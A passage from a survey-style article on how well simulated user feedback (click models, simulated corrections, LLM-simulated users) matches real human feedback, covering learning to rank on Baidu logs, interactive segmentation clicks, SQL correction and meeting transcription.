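**Whether people can check an output seems to depend at least as much on the task and the interface as on their skill.** Bilingual experts with detailed instructions still disagreed about eBay's titles, while the nine people who checked map queries didn't need to know the query language. People can see the mistake when the interface highlights a phrase or lists plain statements, but not when it shows a row of stars under a jumble of keywords.

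A simulation that returns only "right" or "wrong" will underestimate how much a system can learn from people who explain themselves. The film bot learned more from workers' comments than from simulated verdicts, and eBay's system learned words from shoppers' queries that no rating could have supplied.

Another reason to be careful with the successes is that in four of the five experiments, the researchers recruited the participants and asked them to respond to every output. This avoids the missing responses and mixed motives that make ordinary feedback hard to use. Only eBay's log came from customers using the site for their own purposes, and its explicit ratings were the only feedback from which the system learned nothing.

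Most of these experiments also judged success by gold labels. A translation system that learned to please its readers in ways the reference translations don't reflect would have looked like a failure. On eBay, one version raised its expected shopper rating, as estimated by a model trained on shoppers' star ratings, while BLEU barely changed. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues attribute this to the rating model, which overrated translations with serious faults. That explanation is convincing here, given how weakly the stars were related to translation quality. With more reliable users, a gap between their approval and the gold labels could just as well mean that the labels miss something users value.

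A team with a log of real feedback can run eBay's shuffling test, which randomly reassigns the ratings, before trusting any forecast. If the system learns just as much from the shuffled ratings, the real ones aren't contributing anything, however well the simulation went.

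## How are clicks simulated from relevance labels, and do the results hold for real clicks?

People seldom rate search results, so most of the feedback a search company gets is clicks. *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2017), a paper on comparing search systems, notes that most researchers have no access to a search engine and usually simulate its users instead. These researchers take documents that experts have graded for relevance and use a click model to turn the grades into clicks.

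The usual datasets come from Microsoft, Yahoo and the search engine Istella. One of Microsoft's, MSLR-WEB10K, has 10,000 queries with about 125 documents each, and every document has a grade from 0 (not relevant) to 4 (perfectly relevant). The dataset represents each pair of query and document by 136 numbers instead of the text. These numbers describe such things as how well the words match. A **ranker**, the part of a search engine that orders results, learns to compute a score from them.

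In a simulated search, the program draws a query and the ranker returns its top ten documents. The click model uses their grades to simulate which ones get clicked. The ranker then learns from the clicks, without access to the grades. Afterwards, researchers use grades to test the ranker on new queries, usually with a score called nDCG. This score adds up credit for the grades of the top results, with less credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the highest that any order could achieve, so a perfect order scores 1.

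### Users who read from the top

In the **cascade model**, a user reads the results one by one from the top, clicks on each with a probability that depends on its relevance grade, and may leave satisfied after a click. *Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2018) lists these probabilities for three kinds of user.

| User | Probability of | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
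|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | clicking | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| | leaving after a click | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Navigational | clicking | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| | leaving after a click | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Informational | clicking | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| | leaving after a click | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The perfect user reads the whole page and never clicks on an irrelevant result. The navigational user wants one particular page, such as a bank's login page, and usually leaves after finding it. The informational user has no specific need and clicks on many results, so their clicks are the noisiest. A navigational user is 19 times as likely to click on a grade 4 result as on a grade 0 result, while an informational user is 2.25 times as likely.

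In this model, the clicks on a result depend on the results above it. Suppose the first result has grade 4 and the second has grade 2. The probability that a navigational user clicks on the first result and then leaves is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. The other 14.5% of these users reach the second result, and half of them click on it, so its click rate is about 7%. The same document would have a click rate of 50% at the top of the page.

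Oosterhuis and de Rijke took this set-up from earlier simulations and offer no evidence from real searchers for its numbers. They used it to test a new learning method, which infers from clicks which of two documents users prefer. After 10,000 simulated searches on Microsoft's data, the method's nDCG was 0.427 with perfect users, 0.406 with navigational ones and 0.368 with informational ones. An older method reached only 0.331 with perfect users.

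They also proved that their method learns the right preferences if users meet five conditions. One condition is that, in the same surroundings, a better document is more likely to get a click. In every row of the table, the click probability rises with the grade, so the simulated users meet this condition by design. The experiment therefore could not show whether real users meet it.

Six years later, Wang (2024), in *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, still used the same table for the Microsoft, Yahoo and Istella data. Wang points out that a public log of real clicks could not have replaced the simulated ones, because a method that learns while it serves users determines what they see next.

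### Users who overlook the lower results

The other common click model separates two things that the user does. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes them as examining a result and finding it attractive. In the **position-based model**, the chance of examination depends only on the result's place on the page, and attractiveness depends only on the result itself. The click probability is their product:

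P(click) = P(examined at rank *k*) × P(click if examined).

Researchers usually make examination fall with rank as

P(examined at rank *k*) = (1/*k*)^γ,

where γ sets the strength of the **position bias**, the tendency to click on higher results whatever their quality. With γ = 0 users examine everything.

The second factor comes from the grade. Niu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models*, calculate it for a grade *y* as

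0.1 + 0.9 · (2^*y* − 1) / 15,

which turns grades 0 to 4 into click probabilities of 0.1, 0.16, 0.28, 0.52 and 1. The 0.1 stands for mistaken clicks on irrelevant results.

Now suppose that a search engine has put an irrelevant document (grade 0) first and a highly relevant one (grade 4) fourth.

| Result | Click rate at γ = 1 | Click rate at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, fourth place | 1 × 1/4 = 25% | 1 × 1/16 = 6.25% |
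| Irrelevant, first place | 0.1 × 1 = 10% | 0.1 × 1 = 10% |

At γ = 1, the relevant document gets more clicks despite its low position, so a ranker that only counted clicks would move it up. At γ = 2, the irrelevant document has the higher click rate, and the same ranker would leave it on top no matter how much data it had. The two click rates are equal at a γ of about 1.66.

### Correcting clicks for position

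**Unbiased learning to rank** is a family of methods for removing such biases from clicks. The best-known method divides each click by its propensity, the probability that the user examined the result. The earlier section on logged choices uses the same weighting, but there the propensity is the probability that the system picks an answer.

At γ = 2 a user examines the fourth result with probability 1/16, so each click on it counts 16 times. The relevant document's weighted click rate becomes 0.0625 × 16 = 1, and the irrelevant one keeps its 0.1. In general, if *e* is the examination probability and *r* the click probability after examination, the average weighted click is

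*e* · *r* / *e* = *r*.

The result no longer depends on position. This works only if users have some chance of examining every relevant document and the researcher knows *e*. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) still describes the guarantee as holding "under suitable assumptions".

The method succeeds in a simulation that uses the position-based model because it divides by the same *e* that the simulator multiplies by. Such an experiment can show how many clicks the method needs, which matters because weights of 16 or more make the results erratic. It provides little evidence about how well the method works for searchers who don't behave as the model assumes.

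Wrong weights can also make irrelevant documents look relevant. Suppose γ is really 1 but the researcher believes it is 2. An irrelevant document in tenth place has a click rate of 0.1 × 1/10 = 1%. The researcher multiplies this by 100 instead of 10 and gets 1, the same as for a highly relevant document in first place.

Search companies can measure *e* by shuffling the results for some users, but this gives those users worse rankings. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate *e* from ordinary logs. One of these, the dual learning algorithm, learns the examination probabilities and the ranker together, using each to improve the other.

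### Changing the simulated user and the initial ranker

Niu and colleagues wanted to know how far the good results depended on the usual simulation, which looked unrealistic to them in two ways. The simulated users nearly always followed the position-based model, and the initial ranker, which orders the results shown to those users, was poor. Researchers typically trained this ranker on 1% of the labelled data.

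They tried two other kinds of user. One follows the dependent click model, a relative of the cascade model. After clicking on the result at rank *l*, this user reads on with probability 0.6/*l*. The other compares two neighbouring results at a time and either clicks on one or moves down. The table gives nDCG for the top five results on Yahoo's data, starting from the usual poor initial ranker. That ranker scored 0.618, and a ranker trained on all the labels scored 0.715.

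| How the new ranker treated clicks | Position-based users | Dependent-click users | Comparing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Position weights, true values | 0.699 | not tested | not tested |
| Position weights, estimated from the log | 0.638 | 0.615 | 0.672 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Dependent-click weights, estimated from the log | 0.681 | 0.695 | 0.687 |

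With the true weights, the correction closed 83% of the gap between the initial ranker and full supervision, compared with 43% for uncorrected clicks. Earlier papers had reported this success. With weights estimated from the log, the same method did worse than no correction, even though the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumed. When users were simulated with the dependent click model, it did no better than the initial ranker. Niu and colleagues blame the estimates, which were especially poor when the initial ranker always showed the documents in the same order.

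Corrections could still work when simulated users didn't behave as the corrections assumed. The dual learning algorithm beat uncorrected clicks with all three kinds of simulated user, though only slightly. Dependent-click weights did well even with position-based users, perhaps because they leave a page's only click unweighted and so can't magnify a mistaken click far down the page.

Correction helped less when the initial ranker was better. When Niu and colleagues trained the initial ranker on 20% of the labels, most corrections still improved on it, but several no longer beat training on uncorrected clicks. A good ranker already puts relevant documents near the top, where users look, so position bias hides fewer of them. Clicks on low results are then more likely to be mistakes, and the correction gives these clicks the largest weights. The usual simulation used a weaker initial ranker,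 which gave the corrections more room to help, but a working search engine presumably has a good one.

Shuffling the results also removed the advantage of correcting for position bias. When the initial order was completely random, every document appeared equally often in every position, so the bias averaged out, and uncorrected clicks gave the best rankers.

The size of the benefit also depended on the dataset. With position-based users and the poor initial ranker, the dual learning algorithm gained 0.007 over uncorrected clicks on Yahoo's data and 0.051 on Microsoft's. The formula for turning grades into clicks seemed to matter too. Propensity ratio scoring had beaten uncorrected clicks in its original paper but did not here. Niu and colleagues suspect that this is because the original simulation had only two levels of relevance, whereas in theirs each higher grade gets more clicks, which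 makes raw clicks more reliable.

### The test on Baidu's logs

In 2022 Zou and colleagues, at the Chinese search company Baidu and elsewhere, released a log of real searches large enough to test these methods. It covers more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, with the text of the queries and results in coded form. For evaluation, experts graded 397,572 pairs of queries and documents. Zou and colleagues tried four corrections for position bias and found that overall none did significantly better than uncorrected clicks.

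Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* because they doubted it. A random order of the test documents scored higher than every ranker in the original comparison. The original team had also taken its position weights from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users. Over 20% of the documents in the log were placeholders with no useful content.

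Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the position bias from the log and trained new language models to represent the text. They then trained small rankers on about 1.8 million sessions. The table shows results using representations from their own language model. DCG is nDCG before normalization. It is calculated here for the top ten results, and higher is better. Click prediction error is the negative log-likelihood of the real clicks, and lower is better.

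| Training method | Correction for position | DCG by expert grades | Click prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | None | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| | Two-tower model | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| | Regression-EM | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| | Inverse propensity weights | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Results on a page together | None | 7.84 | not measured |
| | Inverse propensity weights | 7.89 | not measured |
| | Dual learning algorithm | 7.89 | not measured |
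| LambdaRank | None | 8.23 | not measured |
| | Pairwise debiasing | 8.22 | not measured |

(A two-tower model has one part that scores the document and another that scores its position, and adds the two. Regression-EM estimates relevance and examination in turn. LambdaRank is a training method that concentrates on the mistakes that cost the most DCG.)

All three corrections in the first group made click predictions more accurate, so they had captured some of the real effect of position on clicks. But the rankings barely improved when measured by the experts' grades, and inverse propensity weights made them worse in the first group. The largest gain from any correction in the table is 0.11, while switching from the first training method to LambdaRank without any correction gained 0.69.

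Larger experiments were no more conclusive. Hager and colleagues trained six language models from scratch, each on 512 million documents drawn from the log with repeats. When the training treated each result separately, the uncorrected model had a DCG of 7.25, the two-tower model 7.46, and the model with inverse propensity weights 6.30. When it treated a page's results together, the uncorrected model scored 8.48, the best of the six, and the two corrections lowered this to 7.45 and 7.80.

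BM25, a formula from the 1990s, rates documents by how well their words match the query. It scored 9.54 without any training and beat every ranker trained on clicks, even those that had the BM25 score among their inputs.

Later work has narrowed this gap only a little. *RewardRank* (2025) presents a method that learns to predict whether a page will get any clicks, then looks for orders that should attract them. Trained on Baidu's real clicks, it scored 8.42, better than LambdaRank but much worse than BM25.

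### Why did the corrections not improve the rankings?

Hager and colleagues estimated position bias in four ways, and all four showed that users give much more attention to the top of the page. They therefore rule out the simplest explanation for the failure, an absence of position bias.

The data faults found in the original experiment are a more plausible explanation for why correction didn't help, but probably not the right one. They explain why the first scores were so low, but correction still gave no reliable benefit after the main faults identified were fixed and each method was tuned separately.

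Position may be only one of several biases. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked at how many results Baidu's users click on. Of the sessions with any clicks, about two-thirds had one, a third had two and 1.2% had more. If a user sees five good results and clicks on one, the ranker learns from the other four as if they were bad. Dividing by the examination probability doesn't correct these false negatives, since the user may well have looked at all five results.

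Under the published probabilities, the cascade model's informational user would click on an average of 3.4 results on a page of ten irrelevant ones, while Baidu's users averaged 0.69 clicks per session.

Yu and colleagues also found that rankers learned more from sessions whose only click was on the first or fourth result than from those whose only click was on the second or third. They think this is because a phone screen usually fits three results. A user who scrolls down to the fourth has probably rejected the first three, while one who clicks on the second may not have rejected the first.

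They designed a correction that gives less weight to sessions likely to contain many false negatives and combined it with position weights. The next table gives nDCG for the top ten results on 5,201 of Baidu's expert-graded queries.

| Method | nDCG |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.477 |
| Clicks, no correction | 0.495 |
| Clicks, inverse propensity weights | 0.493 |
| Clicks, dual learning algorithm | 0.495 |
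| Clicks, Yu and colleagues' correction | 0.502 |

Correcting for position alone again made no difference. The new correction produced a significant gain, but of only 0.007, and mostly on rare queries. So other biases do seem to be part of the explanation, though the ones tried so far account for little. (Click-trained rankers beat BM25 here, perhaps because one of their inputs was a relevance score from a strong language model that a competition team had built for Baidu's data.)

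*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that people with different interests or devices send different queries. It proposes a correction that balances how much attention documents get across all the searches for a query, instead of within each search. Hager and colleagues doubt that such complications fully explain the results on Baidu, because position-based corrections still helped somewhat in simulations with more complex users, and the position bias on Baidu was large.

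The strength of Baidu's own ranker may matter more, as the simulations of Niu and colleagues would suggest. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines reports that two-tower models get worse as the search engine that supplied their clicks gets better. If a search engine always shows a document in the same position, the clicks can't reveal whether users responded to the document or its position. Hager and colleagues considered this unlikely for Baidu because their four estimates of position bias agreed. This agreement is not conclusive, because three of the four estimates relied on the same documents appearing in different positions, and they concede that these changes in position were probably not random. For example, the engine might have moved a document up using information about the user that the log leaves out. The full version of *Unidentified and Confounded?* also finds that the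 search engine's choices can distort these models in practice even when documents change position.

The most convincing explanation for BM25's success is that the rankers were trained and tested on different data. They learned from the top ten results that Baidu's engine had selected for each query, but the experts also graded documents from much further down, among the top 1,000 candidates. Nearly all of the top ten presumably contain the query's words, so word matching does little to predict which of them will get a click. It is much more useful for identifying off-topic documents among the 1,000 candidates, but users were never shown those documents, so the log has no record of users skipping them. Also, only 13% of the test queries occur in the training log.

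Finally, experts and users may want different things. An expert grades how well a document matches a query, but the searcher may have read the first result yesterday, or may want a page that lets her do something rather than one that describes it. This would explain why the corrections predicted clicks better without agreeing better with the experts' grades, but the mismatch between training and test would produce the same pattern. Real clicks on the documents that experts graded would help to separate the two explanations, and Hager and colleagues ask for such data.

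**This last explanation is the most serious one for simulation, because simulated users cannot disagree with the experts.** Their clicks are generated from the experts' grades, so a method that removes position bias perfectly must recover the experts' order, whereas on real logs it recovers the order users prefer. If Jagerman and de Rijke are right that clicks capture people's interests better than professional grades do, some of the corrected rankers may have served Baidu's users better than their scores suggest. Only a test with users could show that. Hager and colleagues also stress that their findings apply to this one dataset.

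### Click models fitted to real searches

Click models can also take their probabilities from a log instead of experts' grades. Breuer, Fuhr and Schaer (2023), in *Validating Synthetic Usage Data in Living Lab Environments*, studied whether this would help small search services, which have few users and don't want to test bad rankers on them. A **living lab** is a search service that lets outside researchers test their systems on its visitors. It usually compares two rankers by **interleaving**, which mixes their results on one page and checks which ranker's results get more clicks. Breuer and colleagues hoped simulated clicks could filter out the worst systems before these live tests.

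One study built three click models from logs of the 50 most frequent queries on Trip, a medical search engine. The simplest model sets a document's click probability for a query to the share of past users who clicked on it when it appeared for that query. The other two, both variants of the cascade model, also estimate how likely users are to keep looking through the results after a click.

Breuer and colleagues tested whether click models could put several rankers in the right order. The first set had five rankers of very different quality. The best used a good modern formula, others used simple word counts or document length, and the worst gave every document a score of zero. When they scored each ranker by how likely clicks on its results were, the simplest click model reproduced the order perfectly with 20 logged sessions per query, while the two more complex models needed more data.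 When they simulated interleaving with 100 sessions per query, all three models got the order right.

This is an easy test because, on experts' grades, the best ranker had an nDCG of 0.56 and the worst almost zero. The second set was closer to an engineer's daily work. Its rankers were versions of one ranker, each of which gave slightly more weight to document length, a bad criterion. In simulated interleaving, none of the click models could put these versions in order. The results only separated the versions that were better than the one used for comparison from those that were worse.

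A fitted click model also has no data on documents that never appeared in the log. Breuer and colleagues used three click models to evaluate a language model that reorders BM25 results. When the language model could choose from 30 to 60 documents, the click models gave conflicting results on whether it was an improvement, apparently because it moved up documents with no click history. This is a problem when testing a new system, which is useful mainly for finding what the old one missed. Expert grades avoid this problem if they cover enough documents.

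*SimEval-IR* (2026), a public benchmark for simulated searchers, compares simulated clicks directly with real ones. Its simulators click on the same result pages that real people saw, in 1,257 sessions from a research collection and in samples of 2,000 from an old AOL log. One simulator ignores relevance and clicks in proportion to 1/rank. It is a good control because a click model that matches real clicks no better than this one gets no benefit from its relevance labels.

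Neither approach replaces a trial with live users. Breuer and colleagues simulated the living lab as well as the clicks, and they leave to future work whether the rankers that win in simulation also win with real visitors. Such a trial would be hard to run on the services that need it most. Earlier living labs often collected too few clicks to say with confidence which of two systems was better, which is why researchers simulate clicks there.

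## Do simulated corrections resemble the ones people make?

A click on a search result is only weak evidence that a user liked it. Some systems also let users point to a mistake or describe how to fix it. A correction gives the system much more information than a thumbs down, but it is also harder to simulate. A simulated thumbs up or down can only be wrong about whether the user approves, while a simulated correction can also pick a mistake the user would have missed or describe it in a way the user never would.

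### Clicking on mistakes in an image

**Interactive segmentation** means outlining an object in an image with a user's help, for example to cut it out of a photo. The user clicks on the object, and the system returns a mask, which is its estimate of the area the object covers. The user then corrects the mask with positive clicks on parts the system missed and negative clicks on parts it wrongly included.

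Researchers can't collect one set of real corrections and reuse it for every system, because each correction responds to one system's mistakes. They usually simulate the clicks from the gold outline instead. *SkipClick* (2025), which deals with pictures of winter sports, describes the standard procedure:

1. Compare the mask with the gold outline to find the missed pixels and the wrongly included ones.
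2. For each of these pixels, measure the distance to the nearest edge of its error region.
3. Click on the pixel with the greatest distance. The click is positive if the system missed that pixel and negative if it wrongly included it.

Suppose the system has missed a dog's ear, 40 pixels across, and included a round patch of sofa, 60 pixels across. The program puts a negative click in the middle of the sofa patch, 30 pixels from its edge. It then gets a new mask and repeats the procedure until the mask is close enough to the gold outline.

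*NegROI* (2026) describes this simulated user as an oracle that always clicks on the most informative mistake. Researchers disagree about how realistic that is. *UniPro* (2026), which works on medical images, places simulated clicks in the middle of the largest error to reflect how users typically correct substantial mistakes. *MEOW* (Winter, Wimmer and colleagues, 2026), also on medical images, calls simulated users sufficient for training and evaluation. *SkipClick* adds random clicks during training because a person would choose other positions. *RBA* (2026), a method for outlining blood vessels, follows the standard rule but notes that a real user does not have the gold outline.

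### Half a million real clicks

*RClicks* (Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the standard rule against 475,544 clicks by paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka. The workers used computers and phones to click on ordinary images from five public datasets.

The workers had to know which object to select, but showing them its outline could influence where they clicked. The researchers therefore used 100 pictures to compare several ways of presenting the object. They treated a written description as the least biased, since it reveals no outline. Workers who saw a black-and-white silhouette tended to click on its geometric centre, much as the simulation does, so using silhouettes would have made the standard simulation look more realistic than it is. On only 41% of pictures did a statistical test find no significant difference between their clicks and those of workers who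 read a description. Showing the object cut out on a grey background raised this share to 58%, so the researchers chose that method.

In the main study, each worker saw the picture for 1.5 seconds, the cut-out object for two seconds and the picture again for 1.5 seconds before clicking. This produced 185,349 first clicks. For the other 290,195 clicks, the researchers ran three segmentation systems on the first clicks, kept the best imperfect mask for each object and asked workers to click on an error in it.

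The standard click usually landed near a spot that many people had chosen, but on some pictures it was far from the most popular spot. Where people's clicks formed several clusters, a single click could represent only one of them.

Antonov and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict where people click. It takes the picture, the gold outline and the error region, and gives each pixel a probability of being clicked. On pictures held back from training, clicks drawn from this model matched real ones in 55% of cases by the same test. Random clicks weighted towards the centre of the error region matched in 14% of cases, and clicks spread evenly over it matched in 10%.

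On the same dataset, the clicks of computer users and phone users matched in 70% of cases, which suggests that the fitted model resembles real users nearly as closely as these two groups resemble each other. The comparison is rough because the test finds fewer differences when there are fewer clicks to compare.

### How the scores and rankings changed

The usual score is the average number of clicks, up to 20, that a system needs to reach 90% overlap with the gold outline. Overlap means intersection over union (IoU), the area the mask and the gold outline share divided by the total area they cover together. The table compares the standard clicks with clicks drawn from the fitted model on three of the datasets. Lower scores are better.

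| System | DAVIS, standard → realistic | COCO-MVal, standard → realistic | TETRIS, standard → realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR-ICL | 4.24 → 4.53 | 2.70 → 2.70 | 2.01 → 2.12 |
| SAM 2.1, largest version | 4.28 → 4.44 | 3.44 → 3.51 | 2.73 → 2.81 |
| SAM 2, largest version | 4.30 → 4.39 | 3.40 → 3.42 | 2.69 → 2.74 |
| SimpleClick, largest version | 4.78 → 5.00 | 2.65 → 2.57 | 2.26 → 2.36 |
| SimpleClick, smallest version | 7.54 → 8.35 | 5.03 → 5.86 | 4.66 → 5.49 |

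Antonov and colleagues conclude that the standard simulation underestimates users' effort by 5% to 29%. The averages in the table rise by at most 18%, and one falls. The results differ because the researchers reached their figures by calculating the percentage change for each object and then averaging those percentages. If one object goes from 1 click to 1.5 and another from 10 to 9.5, the average increase is 22.5%, although the total is still 11 clicks. The total is a better basis for budgeting a large labelling project, and by that measure the problem appears smaller.

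Scores from standard and realistic clicks were highly correlated, and rankings were mostly stable, but the order changed among the best systems. On DAVIS, CFR-ICL came first with standard clicks but third with realistic ones, behind the two SAM models. On COCO-MVal, the two largest versions of SimpleClick swapped first and second place, while on TETRIS the top two systems stayed in the same order. The gaps between these systems are small, so the standard simulation can be used to tell good systems from bad ones, but not to reliably identify the best.

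The choice of click mattered more than the averages suggest. When the researchers sorted possible clicks by probability, systems needed 3% to 79% more clicks with the least likely tenth than with the most likely tenth. These figures are again averages of percentages. Standard clicks mostly produced better masks than even the most likely human clicks, which may be because developers train their systems on similar simulated clicks. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that systems tend to overfit to the standard rule, so moving a click slightly could sharply lower mask quality.

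The realistic clicks are still simulated. Antonov and colleagues could compare them with real ones only for the first click, where the resulting scores were very similar. They also warn that people may click differently on medical images. This warning applies to *UniPro*, *RBA* and *MEOW*, which are all medical and whose users would be specialists instead of crowd workers.

To collect corrections, the researchers had to show workers which area was wrong, so the data record where people click within a known error, but not which errors they would have noticed themselves.

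### Boxes drawn by hand

Some of the same researchers later studied another way of selecting an object, drawing a box around it. A simulation normally uses the tightest box that fits the gold outline. For *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) collected 25,000 boxes from 2,500 people, 50 for each of 500 everyday and medical images. A box is a first instruction rather than a correction, but simulated boxes may also differ from the ones people draw.

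Tests with the tight boxes overestimated the quality of the masks that people got. For the same object and system, mask quality also varied between users by about 15% on average. Surprisingly, the accuracy of a person's box was only weakly correlated with the quality of the mask (0.4 or less on most datasets), and moving a box by a single pixel could change the mask a great deal. A simulator whose boxes look human may still misrepresent how well a system works for people, so researchers should compare the resulting masks as well as the boxes.

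People may also prefer gestures other than clicking. Moskalenko and colleagues cite a study in which users who could choose freely circled the object in more than 70% of cases and clicked in fewer than 15%.

### Written corrections of database queries

Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) simulated written corrections in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*. In their setting, a system turns a question into an SQL query and explains the query in plain English. The user writes a sentence about what is wrong, and a second model uses that sentence to repair the query. The second model needs many training examples, but crowd workers took about six minutes to write each correction in SPLASH, the dataset used in the paper.

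The simulation first compares the wrong query with the gold query and lists the edits needed to correct it. A program puts each edit into a template, such as "find [correct column] in place of [wrong column]". T5, a language model trained on the SPLASH corrections, then rewrites the templates to sound more like a person. The next table shows these steps for the question "How many dogs went through any treatments?"

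| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Gold query | Count the different dogs in the treatments table |
| Wrong query | Count the rows in the breeds table |
| Template | Use the treatments table instead of breeds, and count different dogs instead of rows |
| Simulated correction | Use the treatments table and count the distinct dogs |
| Human correction | Use the treatments table instead of breeds |

The worker noticed only one of the two mistakes. A system that followed the human correction literally would count treatments instead of dogs, so a dog treated twice would count twice.

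To score the simulated corrections, Yan and colleagues trained an evaluator that matches the words of a correction with those of the template. Human corrections were sometimes inaccurate or incomplete, so they did not use them as the reference. The evaluator was good at telling a human correction from 50 copies in which a program had swapped in the wrong names. Its scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of simulated corrections (0.19), though BLEU's correlation was even weaker (0.03).

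Those ratings did not measure resemblance to human feedback either. The raters, graduate students in computer science, gave top marks to corrections that covered every edit and at most a middling mark to incomplete ones. The worker's sentence about the dogs would therefore have scored lower than the simulated one. A simulator chosen by these ratings is likely to be more thorough than real users.

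Yan and colleagues also removed 805 examples in which the system had left out or wrongly added a whole subquery, because the human feedback on them was very noisy. In one, the question was which film studios had never worked with a certain director, and the worker wrote only "don't repeat". Removing such examples makes sense for training, but simulated and human corrections probably differ most in these cases.

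The simulated corrections were still useful for training. Yan and colleagues generated about 2,400 of them for mistakes by another system, EditSQL, and added them to the human corrections in the training data. Tested on corrections that people had written, the repair model fixed 29.2% of EditSQL's faulty queries, up from 25.7% without the simulated ones. The percentages fit a test set of 284 queries, so the gain is only about ten queries, from a single training run. Adding the raw templates instead brought no gain, although they describe the same edits. This suggests that the gain came from the human-like wording.

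In another experiment, the researchers kept only 5%, 10% or 20% of the human corrections and simulated the rest. The repair model trained on this mix did about as well as one trained on all the human corrections. It seems to matter little for training that the simulated corrections are too thorough, but it would matter more in a test. Yan and colleagues observe that their model often repaired only some of the mistakes in a query because the human correction was incomplete or inaccurate. Testing with simulated corrections would probably have made the model look better than it is.

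### Correcting who said what in a meeting

A program can list exactly how two queries or two outlines differ. When the gold label is a conversation, a language model may have to find the mistake, and it can get this wrong even when given the correct answer.

In *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, He, Guan and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) built an assistant that transcribes a meeting, labels each passage with a speaker and shows a short running summary. If the summary attributes Rosa's remark to Sara, a participant can tell the assistant, which then corrects the label and uses the passage as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

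To simulate the participants, the researchers gave GPT-4o the true transcript and the assistant's summary. After every ten passages, the model looked for a wrongly credited remark and wrote a correction. The researchers checked the corrections for eight meetings by hand and found that only 30 of 82 (36.6%) were accurate. They then improved the prompts and added a step in which the model checked each correction before sending it. This left 57 corrections, of which 45 (78.9%) were accurate.

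The simulator caused six of the 12 remaining errors, typically by naming the wrong person when several had talked about the same subject. The other six arose because the speech recogniser had merged different speakers' words. Accuracy on new meetings may be lower, since He and colleagues had refined the prompts on these eight meetings. They also didn't measure how often real participants give wrong corrections, so 78.9% could be better or worse than human accuracy.

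On 16 other meetings, the simulated corrections reduced the share of speech that the assistant credited to the wrong person from 17.3% to 10.4%. The simulated participants made one correction every 104.5 seconds on average.

A small trial with people suggests that the simulated corrections are too frequent. Three of the researchers used a prototype in conversations totalling 51 minutes and made 13 corrections, or one about every four minutes. Each took about 18 seconds, and the prototype recognised only nine of them as corrections. In the simulation, corrections arrive as text, take no time and are always recognised. At the simulated rate, people who took 18 seconds per correction would spend about a sixth of the meeting correcting the assistant. The simulated and trial rates come from different conversations and software, but the designers of such a system would presumably correct it more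 readily than most users.

### The mistakes people don't notice

All three simulators start from the full difference between the output and the gold label, whereas a person starts from the output and has to notice that something is wrong. The image simulator finds the thickest error on every turn, the query simulator lists every edit, and the meeting simulator compares every summary with the true transcript. The model that wrote the simulated complaints about deliberately damaged answers, described earlier, had the same advantage because it had introduced the errors itself.

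A researcher could make a simulator less thorough by giving it a limited chance of noticing each mistake. Suppose a query contains three mistakes and the simulated user has an independent 60% chance of noticing each one. The user will mention all three only 22% of the time (0.6³) and none of them 6% of the time (0.4³). A system that takes silence as approval would then learn that some faulty queries are correct.

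Real oversights are probably less random than this. The worker in the dog example spotted a wrong table but missed the difference between counting rows and counting dogs, and other users may well miss it too. If nearly everyone overlooks the same kind of mistake, collecting more corrections won't help, because few of them will mention it. A form on which users judge every part of a query, like the one Lawrence and Riezler used for map queries, reduces this problem because it includes the parts users might otherwise have overlooked.

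Simulated users also differ from people in when they stop. The image simulator stops when the mask's overlap with the gold outline reaches a set level. People can only judge that overlap by eye, so some will accept a mask that is still wrong, and others will keep clicking on one that is good enough.

To build oversights into a simulator, researchers first need to measure what people miss when no one shows them where the errors are. *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026), a study of people marking bones in CT scans, uses a method that could be adapted for this. It pairs each mark a person makes with one that a program derives from the gold outline, and counts the program's unpaired marks as misses. Applied to corrections, the same count would show which mistakes people leave uncorrected.

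## Do simulated users judge and react as people do?

The correction simulators in the last section started from a full list of the mistakes. An LLM simulator has a harder task because it must also judge the answer, put that judgment into words and decide whether to continue. Its prompt often contains the gold label.

### What goes into the prompt

Ai and colleagues build their simulated users from two prompts. The first describes a persona, such as a science journalist who has asked a chatbot to turn a research paper into an article for the general public. It also lists what she knows and what she looks for in an article. The second contains the conversation so far and the gold label, which in this example is the title and summary of an article that a person wrote about the same paper. The language model analyses the chatbot's answer, decides whether to continue the conversation and, if so,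 writes the journalist's next message. A separate step scores how satisfactory the answer is, and this score determines the likes and dislikes described earlier.

Ai and colleagues give the simulator the gold label so that it can "act as an oracle". A real journalist would have no finished article to compare with, or she wouldn't have needed the chatbot. If the chatbot's article reads well but leaves out the paper's main finding, she may be happy with it, because nothing in it shows what is missing. The simulated journalist will probably object. The scoring prompt includes the instruction "Score against what the response should contain, not just what it does contain", which suits an examiner but doesn't describe well how readers react.

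Leaving out the gold label only partly solves the problem, because a large language model has learned far more facts than most of the people it imitates and may dispute a claim that a real user would believe.
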